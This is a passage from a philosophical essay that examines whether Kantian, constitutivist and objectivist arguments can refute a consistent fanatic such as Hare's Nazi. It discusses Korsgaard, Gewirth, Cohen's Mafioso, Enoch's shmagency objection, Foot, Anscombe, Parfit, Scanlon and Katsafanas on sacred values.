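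Barbara Herman, an American Kantian, accepts that people need what she calls rules of moral salience before they can use the test well. They learn largely from their upbringing which features of a situation raise a moral question. Freyenhagen replies that the test then can't serve as an independent check on a corrupt society, because such a society is likely to teach the wrong rules. For example, a child brought up by Nazis may learn to notice people's ancestry and ignore their terror.

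Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, claimed that he had always tried to live by Kant's imperative. Kantians answer that he misunderstood it, and one man's misuse of a procedure doesn't prove the procedure worthless. Still, Freyenhagen points out that many people who hid Jews from the Nazis saw that somebody was in danger and never consulted a principle. He judges the Hegelians' case to be slightly stronger.

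Some scholars think that much of this debate misreads Hegel. Sedgwick, in *Metaphysics and Morality in Kant and Hegel*, agrees with Kant's defenders that Kant left plenty of room for facts, judgement and education, but she argues that Hegel never meant to deny this. On her reading, Hegel objected to the sharp separation of pure reason from experience and desire, which implies that a desire can never itself be rational. Tucker, in *Freedom and the Formalization of Experience* (2025), takes Hegel's complaint to be that people draw their maxims from the ideas of right in their history and community, while Kant's theory gives those sources no moral standing. Tucker answers this complaint with Kant's writings on history, and suggests that Kant deliberately left positive duties for people to work out among themselves.

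If Sedgwick is right, Kantians can't satisfy Hegel by taking more facts into account. But Hegel's deeper objection doesn't provide a better argument from consistency. If the content that makes contradictions possible comes from a community, the maxim of a fanatic who lives among fanatics may not contradict anything his community accepts.

### The fanatic's maxim under two descriptions

Hare's Nazi could describe what he is doing in either of these ways (both wordings are invented):

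- I will kill Jews in order to create a society without Jews.
- I will kill anyone who stands in the way of the society I want, in order to create that society and live in it safely.

On Korsgaard's reading of the first test, the first maxim passes. If everyone acted on it, the Nazi would get what he wants sooner. Killing doesn't depend on any practice that would be destroyed if everyone followed his example, and he isn't relying on other people to behave better than he does. If he turned out to be a Jew, others would kill him, which would also serve his maxim's purpose. Caligula's maxim of hurting people in order to increase suffering would pass just as easily.

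The second maxim fails, like that of the man who murders his rival for a job. Communists, monarchists and religious zealots also want particular kinds of society, and the Nazi stands in their way. If they all killed their opponents, he could neither create his society nor live in it safely.

However, this result depends on enough people having rival ideals. In a country of convinced Nazis, the second maxim might pass too. Korsgaard wants a test that doesn't require information about what other purposes people happen to have, but that information seems necessary here.

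The requirement of sincerity should decide which maxim is really the Nazi's. Cantona would have kicked the fan whatever the date, so the date drops out of his maxim. A power-hungry party official would probably kill people of any description who stood in the way of whatever society he wanted, so his maxim is the second one. Hare's fanatic would say that he kills because he thinks a society without Jews is supremely important, not for the sake of whatever he happens to want, and that he would refuse to kill for communism. The detail about Jews has to stay in his maxim because he really does act on it, so the sincerity requirement doesn't rule out his maxim as it ruled out Cantona's excuse.

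A Kantian might insist that the Nazi's maxim include his beliefs. Kant's borrower acts when he *believes* himself to be in need, so perhaps the Nazi's maxim is to kill people whenever he believes that a supremely important ideal requires it. If everyone acted on that maxim, others would kill for their own ideals, and his would probably not survive. But the same test would also rule out the maxim of the partisans who fought him, since they too killed for something they believed supremely important. Kant might have accepted some of this, because he denied that there is ever a right to revolution. Korsgaard counts that view among the least plausible parts of his ethics, along with his claim that we may not lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding.

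### What the fanatic is assumed to will anyway

The first wording still has to pass the second test. Kant asked the man who helps nobody to think of a time when he might need help. Similarly, the Nazi has to imagine that he turns out to be a Jew, and he replies that he would then want to die. To find a contradiction in his will, a Kantian has to show that the Nazi also wills something that his death would defeat.

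According to *About the Groundwork*, a teaching text that explains Korsgaard's reading, the false promiser defeats an end he happens to have, while the man who refuses to help defeats one that every rational agent has, his own well-being or happiness. Korsgaard suggests that two other purposes, being effective in pursuing one's ends and being free to take up new ones, might be essential to having a will, though she calls this only a sketch.

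Death ends all of these, but it also does so for a mother who gives up her life to save her children, and nobody wants her maxim to fail the test. If a rational agent must put her own survival as an agent above every other end, the mother's will contradicts itself. If she may sometimes put another end first, so may the Nazi, who puts his ideal first. The obvious difference is that she saves other people and he kills them. That is the right difference to point to, but it concerns the value of other people's lives, not anything he must will for himself.

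In a note, Freyenhagen says that Kant's second test must concern what a fully rational being could consent to, rather than what people are actually able to will, because Hare's Nazi actually wills his own death. Freyenhagen adds that a fully rational being would be moved only by what pure practical reason requires.

This may save the test from the fanatic, but Korsgaard warns about replies of this kind. Kant was trying to prove that moral conduct is rational, and the proof is circular if we build moral concern into our idea of a rational will. So anyone who says that a fully rational being could not consent to the extermination of a people has to explain why without relying on the fact that extermination is wrong.

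### Humanity and the highest good

*The Original Empty Formalism Objection* suggests that Kant could have answered Pistorius better by appealing to his account of the highest good and his idea of humanity as an end in itself. For Kant, the highest good is virtue together with the happiness that virtuous people deserve. It gives morality an object to aim at, as Pistorius had asked. But Kant defined virtue by the moral law, so people who doubt that the law binds them will also doubt that they have to pursue the highest good.

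The formula of humanity counts much more directly against the fanatic. It requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" Kant meant the capacity for rational and autonomous willing. The Nazi destroys this capacity in millions of people for the sake of a society he admires, so he violates the formula however he words his maxim. Korsgaard says that the formula deals with killing from hatred "without difficulty".

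Kantians also deny that they are smuggling this content in from outside. Freyenhagen reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. If anything has absolute worth, it is an end for every rational being.
2. A good will has absolute worth, and nothing else does.
3. A good will requires the capacity for autonomous willing, because willing well partly consists in using it.
4. So this capacity, which is what Kant calls humanity, is an end for every rational being.

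Freyenhagen thinks Hegel would grant the second premise for the sake of argument, because Hegel was trying to criticize Kant on Kant's own terms. A Nazi has no such reason to grant it. He may say nothing has absolute worth, or that only the race has it. He may even agree that a good will is absolutely valuable but deny that the mere capacity for one is, especially in people who use it to oppose him.

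To show that he is inconsistent, we would have to show that he already accepts the premise he denies. Korsgaard later tries to do this by claiming that people can't value anything without also valuing humanity.

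## The argument from agency

Even if the Nazi denies that humanity has absolute worth and that his victims' preferences count, he can hardly deny that he is trying to do something. Several philosophers have therefore looked for the contradiction in what a person has to accept in order to act. They use constitutive arguments, which are meant to show that an agent is committed to certain norms merely by acting or by valuing anything.

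This would solve a problem with every argument so far, which is that an inconsistent fanatic can usually become consistent by keeping his ideal and dropping something else. If acting required him to accept the premise used against him, he could drop that premise only by ceasing to act.

### Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) made the most ambitious attempt in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Following the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, we can set out his argument in eight steps, all of them things the agent has to think:

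1. I do X for purpose E.
2. E is good.
3. I can't achieve E, or any other purpose, without freedom and well-being, so my freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
4. I must have freedom and well-being.
5. Other people ought not to interfere with my having them.
6. I have a right to freedom and well-being.
7. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
8. All agents have a right to freedom and well-being.

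"Good" in the second step means only that the agent thinks E worth achieving, by whatever standard she uses. A burglar thinks it good to get into the house, and a glutton may think it good to eat a dinner that he knows will make him ill. Gewirth used "freedom" to mean control over one's behaviour through one's own unforced choice. Well-being starts with life, health, food and shelter. It also covers whatever preserves a person's ability to act, such as not being robbed or slandered, and whatever increases it, such as education and income.

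In a summary that Toddington quotes, Gewirth says that agents make these judgements implicitly, so it is enough if they would contradict themselves by denying them. He claims only that every rational agent has to believe in the rights, not to prove that they exist. He thought this let him respect Hume's rule that no "ought" follows from an "is", because he starts from evaluations that agents already make.

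Gewirth concluded that everyone must respect the freedom and well-being of the people affected by her actions as well as her own. She must also help people who can't secure these goods for themselves, if she can do so without a comparable loss to herself.

The fanatic's willingness to die doesn't help him against Gewirth's argument. When Hare asked the Nazi what he would accept if he were the victim, the Nazi accepted death. Gewirth can allow this, because people can waive their own rights, as a patient does when she lets a surgeon cut her open, but they can't waive anyone else's. If all eight steps were sound, Gewirth would have refuted even the purest fanatic, who would have to admit that his victims have a right to life they have not waived, whatever he accepts for himself.

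### From "I must have this" to "you ought to let me have it"

Many critics reject the move from the fourth step to the fifth. Suppose two castaways share a raft with enough water for one. Each can truthfully say, "I must have that water", but neither has to think that the other ought to hand it over. Each may expect the other to fight for it and think no worse of him for doing so. The "must" in the fourth step is about what the agent's own purposes require, while the "ought" in the fifth is an instruction to other people, who may not share those purposes.

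Gewirth replied that an agent who doesn't claim the right has to find it acceptable to be left without freedom and well-being, which she can't do if she considers them indispensable. But the castaway may find going without water unacceptable only in the sense that he will do everything he can to get some. He need not have any opinion about whether the other man is permitted to drink it. Declining to say that people ought to leave you alone is different from saying that they may do as they like with you. Hare's amoralist declines to make either judgement, and Gewirth needs to show that he can't decline both.

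In Gewirth's *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, the right in the sixth step is only prudential, meaning that the agent claims it for her own purposes. It becomes moral when universalizability requires her to grant all other agents the same right. This makes the sixth step easier to accept but weakens the eighth. If my right is just a demand I make in my own interest, I have to admit that others can make the same demand in theirs, but I need not have any reason to comply. If my right does give others a reason to leave me alone, then theirs give me one too, but it is no longer clear how my needs could have established such a right.

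*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) defends an earlier part of the argument, the claim that a prudent person should claim what agents in general need, and not just what she needs for her own particular purposes. It argues that prudence, as Gewirth understood it, requires her to identify with the role of an agent as such, who wants her actions to succeed whatever they turn out to be.

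A fanatic doesn't see himself this way. Only one purpose matters to him, and he wants freedom and well-being only as long as they serve it. His version of the fourth step would be "I must have freedom and well-being unless the ideal requires my death". If he turns this into a right and extends it to everyone, he gets a right to life that lapses whenever the ideal requires somebody's death, which is what he already believed. Most people have good reason to protect their ability to pursue other purposes, because they know they may change their minds. A fanatic may see changing his mind as corruption and might even want to make it impossible.

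### Korsgaard on practical identity

Korsgaard begins with reflection. She thinks other animals simply act on their desires, whereas a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. To answer, the person needs a principle, which comes from what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. She may be a mother, a psychiatrist, a Catholic and somebody's friend. These identities determine which of her desires count as reasons, and she is obliged not to do what they forbid. As a psychiatrist, for example, she must not repeat what her patients tell her.

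Korsgaard's argument so far allows almost any identity. She distinguishes the categorical imperative, which in her usage requires only that people act on some law, from the moral law, which requires them to act on laws that all rational beings could agree to follow together. An egoist has a law and so satisfies the categorical imperative, as does someone who lives for his nation. The Nazi satisfies it too, since he has a very definite idea of who he is and what this requires of him. Korsgaard admits that this part of her argument is formal and "in one sense empty".

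The next stage of the argument is supposed to supply the content. A woman could stop being a psychiatrist or a Catholic, but she needs some practical identity, because without one she would have no reasons and couldn't act. She has this need because she is human, which for Korsgaard means being a reflective animal. Once she realizes this, she can ask whether it matters that human beings live up to their identities. If she says no, she loses all her reasons, including her reasons for being a good psychiatrist. So she has to say yes, and in doing so she values her own humanity.

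Korsgaard later restated the idea in *Valuing Our Humanity*. She argues that when we treat the things that are good for us as good absolutely, and so as worthy of rational pursuit, we express the value we necessarily place on ourselves.

One difficulty is that people don't have to value the conditions of their valuing as ends in themselves. An astronomer can't study a distant galaxy without a telescope, but she values the telescope because of the galaxy. The Nazi can likewise say that he couldn't serve his ideal if he were not a reflective being, but that he matters only because the ideal does. Korsgaard would reply that this gets the order wrong, because things have value only when people confer it on them. She argues separately against realists, who deny this. But if she is right, the Nazi is mistaken about where value comes from, as many decent people are, and he can make that mistake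 without contradicting himself.

Korsgaard's view fits the fanatic badly. According to *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (2025), her view is unusual because she doesn't separate what makes autonomous choosing good for a person from what makes it a choice. This is a plausible account of someone who takes up the cello and finds that it matters to her because she has made it part of her life. But the fanatic doesn't think his ideal is good because he chose it or because it is good for him, and he would accept that it might kill him.

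### From my humanity to yours

Even if everyone must value her own humanity, it doesn't follow that she must value other people's. Korsgaard concedes that consistency can't justify this further step. Consistency can require me to admit that your humanity gives you reasons, just as mine gives me reasons, but I could still ignore your reasons.

To close the gap, Korsgaard borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that nobody could have a language that was impossible in principle to communicate to others. She thinks reasons are public in the same way. If you hear someone call your name, you can keep walking, but then you are ignoring them, which takes some effort. In her main example, you are tormenting a stranger, who says, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" You realize that you would resent it as well as dislike it. You would think your tormentor was obliged to stop, simply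 because you are a person. Since the stranger is a person too, you are obliged to stop.

Korsgaard thinks a stranger's words give you a reason unless you hear them as mere noise, which is impossible if you know the language. But someone can understand a reason without sharing it. A poker player knows exactly why his opponent wants him to fold, and that knowledge gives him no reason to fold. Hare faced much the same problem when he argued that anyone who fully understands a preference must come to share it.

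The stranger's question also fails against the fanatic, because it is essentially the question Hare put to the creditor. It works on people who would resent being tormented, but Hare's Nazi says that if he were a Jew, he would think his killers were doing their duty. He doesn't think they would be obliged to stop, so the question gives him no reason to think he is obliged to spare his victims. Korsgaard set out to find something deeper than people's reactions to imagining themselves in someone else's place, but her last step depends on such a reaction, so it fails against the Nazi too.

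She could try to stop the Nazi earlier in the argument by denying that he may accept his own death. If all value comes from humanity, it seems perverse to destroy humanity for the sake of an ideal that has only the value humanity gave it. His willingness to die would then be another example of his mistake rather than a defence of it. This version would refute him if it were sound.

But Korsgaard holds that an obligation is unconditional when someone would rather die than violate it and lose their identity, so she can hardly say that valuing one's humanity always rules out dying for something. She also says that moral laws don't cancel the laws that come from a person's other identities, or necessarily override them. The Nazi could therefore admit that his victims' humanity gives him some reason to spare them and still think he has a stronger reason to kill them.

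### Cohen's Mafioso

Korsgaard first presented this argument in a series of lectures, and the political philosopher G. A. Cohen replied with the example of a Mafioso who does not care about ordinary morality but lives by a code of strength and honour that binds him as tightly as morality binds anyone. If he has to do something hideous and feels tempted to show mercy, he reminds himself who he is and does it. On Korsgaard's account, he seems to have an obligation to do it.

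Cohen also doubted that obligation depends on identity in the way she thinks. As Downing explains in a blog post on the exchange, Cohen observed that a man may consider some of his own behaviour wrong and yet typical of him. When he behaves that way again, he violates an obligation without threatening his identity.

In a passage that Velleman quotes in *Self to Self*, Korsgaard holds that the Mafioso's obligations are in a sense real, because a person is bound by a law he has made for himself until he makes another. She rejects the "easy way out" of saying that he only feels obliged. But she thinks that if he asked why it matters that he should be strong and honour-bound, he would find that it depends on the value of his humanity. If her other arguments work, this would commit him to valuing everyone's humanity and to giving up his role. She says the rest of us should try to get him to see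 this, and certainly shouldn't encourage him to resist his urges to be merciful.

Her reply is candid, but it gives the Mafioso a conflict only if the argument about humanity succeeds, and it adds no support for that argument. If the argument fails, he can think about his code for as long as he likes and still have the same obligations.

In *Willing the Law*, a 2004 essay reprinted in the same book, Velleman argues that Korsgaard has conceded more than she may have intended. Kant held that the balance of a person's reasons always favours doing the right thing. But if the Mafioso's identity turns his murderous impulses into real reasons, the balance may favour pulling the trigger. His humanity gives him reasons to stop being a Mafioso, but he can't do that in an instant. Velleman concludes that the killing could be rational even though the Mafioso himself is irrational.

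Velleman compares the Mafioso to someone who wants both great wealth and a simple life of reflection. She may weigh her reasons expertly whenever the two goals clash, but there is still something irrational about keeping both. Velleman allows that the Mafioso might suddenly drop his gun and walk away for good. He would be acting against the balance of his present reasons, in what Velleman calls "an irrational leap to a greater rationality". Velleman thinks we can still condemn the killing as immoral.

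Some of Korsgaard's defenders reply that Velleman reads his own theory of agency into hers, and that the Mafioso kills because he hasn't reflected enough. *The Mafioso Case* (2009) goes further and argues that immoralists aren't fully autonomous, because proper practical reflection involves relating to others as having equal standing. Good reflection may well involve this, but the Mafioso can ask why his own way of reflecting isn't proper. The answer can't just be that it leaves out equal standing, because he disputes that proper reflection has to include it.

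Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, describes Igor, who challenges a man to a duel after an insult. Igor grew up in a culture of honour, and this affects which options occur to him and which acts look cowardly before he begins to deliberate. Walden compares this pattern of thought to the grammar of a language. It isn't part of practical reason as such, since other people lack it, but it isn't simply one of Igor's desires either. To get rid of it, he would have to retrain himself, not just decide that duels are foolish. Walden suggests that such features can help determine which value judgements are correct for a person, a possibility he thinks Korsgaard and Street both neglect.

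This helps explain why the Mafioso's code feels like a moral law to him, and why he might feel just as bound by it after someone refuted it. But it doesn't provide a general argument against him. People absorb different patterns from different communities, and a fanatic raised among fanatics will have absorbed patterns that make mercy look like weakness.

### Why be an agent?

The philosopher David Enoch objects to constitutive arguments of every kind. Suppose someone proves that nobody counts as an agent without a certain aim, such as Korsgaard's aim of constituting oneself as a unified person. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who does nearly everything agents do but lacks this aim. If we tell him that his movements don't count as actions, he answers that he is content to be a shmagent.

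Enoch argues that the aims that define agency matter only to someone who has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, someone who moves his rook diagonally is not playing chess, but this gives him no reason to stop unless he has a reason to play chess rather than another game with the same pieces. If the theory has to assume a reason to be an agent, it can't explain where all reasons come from.

The usual reply is that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Someone can quit a chess game and go for a walk, but going for a walk is also an action. The shmagent who asks why he should be an agent is asking for a reason and preparing to assess the answer, which is what agents do. Enoch grants that we can't escape agency but denies that its inescapability gives it authority. If guards force a prisoner to play chess every afternoon, he doesn't acquire a reason to care about checkmate merely because he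 can't quit.

The prisoner can judge chess by purposes he has outside the game, such as getting home. But nobody has purposes outside agency, so it is hard to see from what position anyone could judge agency pointless. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that constitutivists don't need to answer Enoch's question, because the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) agrees that philosophers have considerably overestimated the objection, but holds that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from.

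Street raises a different problem by asking what it means to say that an agent "must" value her humanity. The claim might be a conceptual truth, like the truth that a parent must have children. But that truth gives a childless man no reason to have children. Or the claim might be that there is a reason to value humanity regardless of what anyone thinks, in which case the Kantian has become a realist.

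A Kantian can reply that the "must" is the ordinary requirement to take the means to one's ends, which Street accepts. Anyone with a purpose has a reason to take the means that every purpose requires, such as staying alive. Even a person planning suicide has to stay alive long enough to carry it out. The reply is persuasive, but it supports only the first four of Gewirth's steps. It establishes that each agent has a reason to protect her own ability to act, as long as she has some purpose to pursue.

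The fanatic is plainly an agent in the ordinary sense. He deliberates, makes plans and keeps to them, so he can't excuse himself by saying that he has opted out of agency. But if agency requires only this much, he already meets its requirements. If it also requires valuing everyone's humanity, he can reply that he must be a shmagent, someone who plans and chooses without meeting that further requirement, and that a shmagent can still organize a massacre. To answer him, a constitutive argument has to show that ordinary planning and choosing already involve valuing humanity. Gewirth's fifth step and Korsgaard's last step were supposed to show this, but each is the weakest step in its argument.

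Robert Nozick imagined an argument so powerful that anyone who refused to accept its conclusion would die. He pointed out that a person could still refuse. Hare's fanatic might do so.

### Elstein's repair of Hare's theory

Elstein uses a constitutive argument for a more limited purpose, to support the universalizability that Hare's theory depends on. Hare derived universalizability from the meaning of moral words, so an opponent can avoid it by giving up those words. He might say that he "shmoralizes" instead of moralizing, and that shmoralizing guides his conduct in much the same way but lets him treat like cases differently whenever he chooses. Elstein tries to answer this objection by arguing that universalizability is an unavoidable condition of agency, which applies whatever words an agent uses.

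Elstein's argument roughly follows Korsgaard's. A person can ask what justifies any norm she acts on, and if she cites another norm, she can ask the same question again. Elstein thinks Humean expressivists have no good way to end this regress. On his account, Kant ended it with a requirement that comes from agency itself and so doesn't rest on any further norm. This requirement leads to the formula of universal law. Elstein remains an expressivist, so he doesn't think the requirement describes a moral fact in the world, but he thinks moral judgements can be objective without such facts.

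If he is right, the amoralist can no longer avoid Hare's argument by refusing to say "ought", and Nora can no longer live by the rule that whatever suits Nora ought to happen. Elstein would also have a better answer to Coetzee, who doubted that consistency alone requires people to leave proper names out of their principles.

None of this directly constrains the fanatic, because he already universalizes. To argue against him, Elstein has to return to the other half of Hare's theory, the balancing of preferences. If the fanatic's preference for his ideal is strong enough, it still outweighs other people's preferences, whether universalizability comes from the meaning of "ought" or from the nature of agency.

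## The view that the limit lies in content

Many philosophers grant that the fanatic is consistent but still think that something is badly wrong with him. They may deny that his principle is a moral one, say that he ignores reasons that apply to him regardless of what he wants, or object to the way he clings to his ideal. An inconsistent fanatic can often become consistent by becoming more ruthless, but these criticisms would still apply to him.

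### What a moral principle can be about

In *Moral Beliefs*, a paper from the late 1950s, the Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot argued that facts limit what people can feel as well as what they can judge. One of her examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* explains, was pride. Whatever a man feels about laying one hand on the other three times in an hour, it isn't pride unless something in the background makes it an achievement, such as his recovering from a stroke.

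Foot said much the same about "good". Suppose a man thinks it good, and even a duty, to clasp his hands three times an hour, and praises other people for doing it. His principle refers to no particular person, he applies it to himself, and he acts on it, so it passes Hare's tests. But Foot thought he had not made a moral judgement, because nothing connects the clasping with anyone's good or harm. In her view, a morality has to be concerned with averting dangers and securing benefits, and people can't choose just any rule as their ultimate moral principle.

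Nazis talked constantly about danger, health and loyalty, which makes Hare's Nazi seem quite unlike the man who clasps his hands. But Hare's fanatic would keep his ideal even after evidence had refuted every claim about danger or benefit. Foot can then say that the fanatic's principle is as pointless as the rule about clasping hands, and deny that it is a moral principle.

The argument is stronger than its silly example suggests, but the fanatic can reply that racial purity is an excellence whether or not it benefits anyone. On many respectable moral views, some things are valuable in this way, such as knowledge that nobody will ever use. Foot would have to explain why racial purity isn't, and it is hard to see how she could do so from the meaning of "moral" alone.

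Hare could also concede the word "moral" to Foot. As Singer's Mercedes example suggested, the fanatic could then call his principle something else and continue the deportations, and Hare's argument would no longer apply to him either.

Refusing to call the fanatic's principle "moral" might have some effect on his followers. People sacrifice a lot for what they believe is a duty, and they might sacrifice less for what they saw as one man's grim taste. But this effect depends on persuading them that his principle isn't moral, and a definition is unlikely to persuade many of them.

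### The saucer of mud

G. E. M. Anscombe, another Oxford philosopher, placed a limit on wanting itself, so no one could avoid it by changing the word. In *Intention* (1957), she imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, says for nothing. He doesn't enjoy the smell, the mud doesn't stand for anything, and he has no use for it. Anscombe thought we would then no longer understand what he meant.

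Her requirement, which *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes, is that someone who wants a thing must see it "under the aspect of some good". He may be wrong about the thing. If a man drinks a useless tonic for his health, we still understand him, because health is a form of good. The man with the mud can't name any form of good that he thinks the mud has.

If Street's eccentrics, such as the one who lives to count blades of grass, can't say what is good about their ends, Anscombe would doubt that they want them in the ordinary sense. A Humean can reply that people often do pointless things, such as avoiding the cracks in the pavement. Hare thought that examples like Anscombe's saucer of mud baffle us because of what human beings happen to want, not because of the logic of wanting. We have little trouble, for instance, understanding a dog that wants to roll in mud.

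The fanatic doesn't need this reply, because Anscombe's own examples treat ends like his as intelligible. She imagined a trapped Nazi, certain to be killed, who uses his last hour to set up a mortar and fire at some Jewish children. Asked why, he says that this is a fitting way for a Nazi to die. Anscombe accepted that this answers the question, because doing what befits one's position is a recognizable form of good. We can understand the man although he is horribly wrong about what it requires. She allowed that even Satan's wish to make evil his good is intelligible, if he thinks goodness is servile and prizes his own defiance.

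Her requirement therefore excludes pointless ends more readily than wicked ones. Caligula would meet it by saying that suffering is a magnificent spectacle or that causing it proves his power. He would be in the same position as the man with the saucer only if he wanted suffering but could say nothing in its favour.

### Parfit's argument from agony

A critic can accept that the fanatic's principle is moral in form and his end is intelligible, and still say that the fanatic has no good reason to pursue it. This criticism requires reasons that don't depend on what the fanatic wants. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued for such reasons by attacking subjectivism, the view that all our reasons for acting come from our desires, or from the desires we would have after informed and careful thought.

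Parfit asks us to imagine a man who knows that something is going to cause him a period of agony. The man has all the relevant facts and has thought about them clearly, but he has no desire to avoid the agony. It won't get in the way of anything else he wants, either. Parfit then argues:

1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, and to try to avoid it.
2. Subjectivism implies that this man has no such reason.
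3. So subjectivism is false.

The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays draws an odd distinction between days, but this man doesn't care about the agony whichever day it falls on. As Parfit describes him, his attitudes don't conflict, so he violates no formal requirement. If he still has a reason to avoid the agony, it must come from what agony is like.

Subjectivists disagree about which premise to reject. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer, 2020) describes the main replies. David Sobel accepts the first premise and rejects the second. Nobody can be in agony without disliking it, and Sobel counts this dislike as a kind of desire, so the man will have a reason to stop the agony once it begins. Sobel adds a transfer principle, which says that if someone will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help bring it about. He compares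 this with the principle that people should take the means to their ends. He thinks both principles only direct a person's existing concerns to the right actions, without adding new ones.

Shemmer is also a subjectivist but thinks Sobel's defence of the transfer principle is circular. Sobel says that a person who follows the principle serves his own concerns, but this assumes that his future concerns count now, which is the point in dispute. They don't count now just because they will be his. His birthday in ten years will also be his, and he has no reason to celebrate it today. Shemmer also imagines someone who will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live for money. It is hard to believe that he must start working now towards a fortune he doesn't yet want.

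Street instead denies the first premise. On her view, someone who really doesn't care about his future agony, and whose other values give him no reason to avoid it, has no reason to avoid it.

Shemmer's own view lies between the two. A young mountaineer jumps from rock to rock along a cliff without a rope, and sincerely says he doesn't care at all that he might spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Shemmer thinks that because people are often wrong about what they care about now, they can have good reason to adopt a settled policy of taking their future seriously. The mountaineer may therefore have a reason to use a rope, despite what he says. But whether someone has such a reason, and how strong it is, will vary from person to person.

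Parfit's first premise will seem obvious to most people, which makes Street's denial of it hard to accept. Sobel does not have to deny it if he can justify the transfer principle. But even if he succeeds, the principle would not give the fanatic a reason to spare his victims, because it transfers reasons only between parts of one person's life, not between people.

Parfit thought that we have reasons to care about other people's agony. If agony gives the sufferer a reason to avoid it because of what it is like, and not because he wants to avoid it, it would be odd if it gave nobody else any reason to prevent it. The argument about the man and his own future does not show that others have such a reason, since an egoist could say that each person's agony gives a reason only to that person. But extending the argument to other people is plausible, and subjectivists have nothing comparable to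 offer.

The fanatic can agree that agony matters and still say that his ideal matters more. He says this even about his own agony, so he will hardly hesitate to say it about other people's. To answer him, an objectivist (Parfit's term for someone who believes in reasons of this kind) has to add that a racially pure society gives nobody any reason to do anything. This is surely true, but it doesn't follow from anything about agony.

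### Wrong without being irrational

Scanlon uses "irrational" only for structural faults. On this usage, someone who never sees that her symptoms matter may be perfectly rational, even though she has overlooked a reason to see a doctor.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon used the distinction against Bernard Williams, who had imagined a man who treats his wife badly and has no desire that would lead him to treat her better, however carefully he reflected. Williams thought we could call this man selfish or brutal but could not truly say he had a reason to change. Scanlon replied that when we call him brutal, we are already saying that he fails to respond to something that counts in favour of acting differently, and the same reply works for the Nazi.

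Foot's later work also helps to separate the fanatic from people he superficially resembles. In *Moral Philosophy*, she discusses a man who said he would rather die than join the SS. She denies that this preference makes his refusal rational, because we would then have to call any choice rational simply because someone made it, or suppose that he had stopped wanting to live and stopped fearing hanging. Hare's fanatic would also rather die than betray his principle. The two men are alike in the strength of their commitments, but a theory of reasons should distinguish them. An objectivist can say that the man who refused to join the SS had an excellent reason to accept death and that the fanatic has none.

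The objectivist needs to explain how anyone knows this. Reasons of the kind Parfit and Scanlon believe in have no effects we could detect with instruments. Both compare them with mathematics, where people also gain knowledge by thinking rather than perceiving. Scanlon recommends reflective equilibrium, in which we start from the judgements we are most confident about, look for principles that would explain them, and revise the judgements and principles in light of each other until they fit.

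But this method works by improving coherence, so the fanatic can use it too. Starting from the judgements he is most confident about, he may end up with a more orderly version of what he already believed. Objectivists can reply that the method leads to truth only if the starting judgements are reasonable, and that his are not. That seems right, but he will say the same about theirs. Unlike mathematicians, who can usually settle a disagreement with a proof, the objectivist and the fanatic share no premises from which a proof could begin.

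Another difficulty for the objectivist is that the fanatic will probably accept the objectivist's general theory. In a passage quoted in Cassam's *Fanaticism* (2021), Hare says that the extreme fascist thinks his ideal ought to exist even if nobody wants it, including himself if his tastes change. So he already believes in reasons that don't depend on desire, and believes he is obeying one. Subjectivism would suit him much less, because it would reduce his sacred cause to something he happens to want.

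The objectivist also has to say why these reasons should move the fanatic. Scanlon answers that rational people are normally moved by the reasons they recognize. The fanatic doesn't recognize these reasons, so he can ignore them without being irrational in Scanlon's sense. Parfit thought it was a mistake to expect more, because whether a consideration counts in favour of an act is a separate question from whether it motivates anyone. The fanatic's indifference doesn't show that he lacks these reasons, just as a man's inability to add doesn't show that arithmetic is false. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it leaves the objectivist in about the same position as the expressivist, able to condemn the fanatic and stop him but with no new way to change his mind.

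### Sacred values and fragile selves

The philosopher Paul Katsafanas looks for the fault in how fanatics hold their values. *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (2019) begins with a case from an 1880 medical journal. Charles Freeman, a farmer and mail carrier in a Massachusetts village, came to believe that God wanted him to sacrifice his daughter, as God had asked Abraham to sacrifice Isaac. He held the knife in the air for a long time so that God could stop him, and then he killed her. He told his neighbours that she would rise on the third day. When she didn't, he calmly pointed out that "day" in scripture can mean a period of uncertain length.

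Freeman's remark about scripture is quite a clever one, and Katsafanas uses it to show that a fanatic's reasoning can be sound almost everywhere. What sets him apart is a fixed point that reasoning cannot touch. Katsafanas calls such a fixed point a sacred value, and Katsafanas, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*, gives it three conditions:

- It is inviolable: the person may not give it up for any amount of an ordinary value.
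- It is incontestable: the person may not even contemplate trading it for most other values.
- It is dialectically invulnerable: no argument would make the person abandon it.

Someone with a sacred value may argue for it at length, as the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik did in a 1,518-page manifesto, but the commitment doesn't depend on how the argument comes out. Katsafanas says that proving it inconsistent with the person's other commitments would have no effect. So a fanatic of this sort would not have given up his ideal even if Hare or Korsgaard had found a contradiction in his attitudes.

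Sacred values are common, and most people who have them are harmless. Katsafanas suggests that Pope Francis was unshakeably committed to certain truths of faith, and nobody would sensibly have called him a fanatic. On Katsafanas's account, a person with a sacred value becomes a fanatic when he also has three other features. His self is fragile, because he needs the value to be sacred to hold himself together. He regards the value as fragile too, because it seems to lose its standing when other people don't accept it. And he identifies with a group that he defines by its shared commitment to the value.

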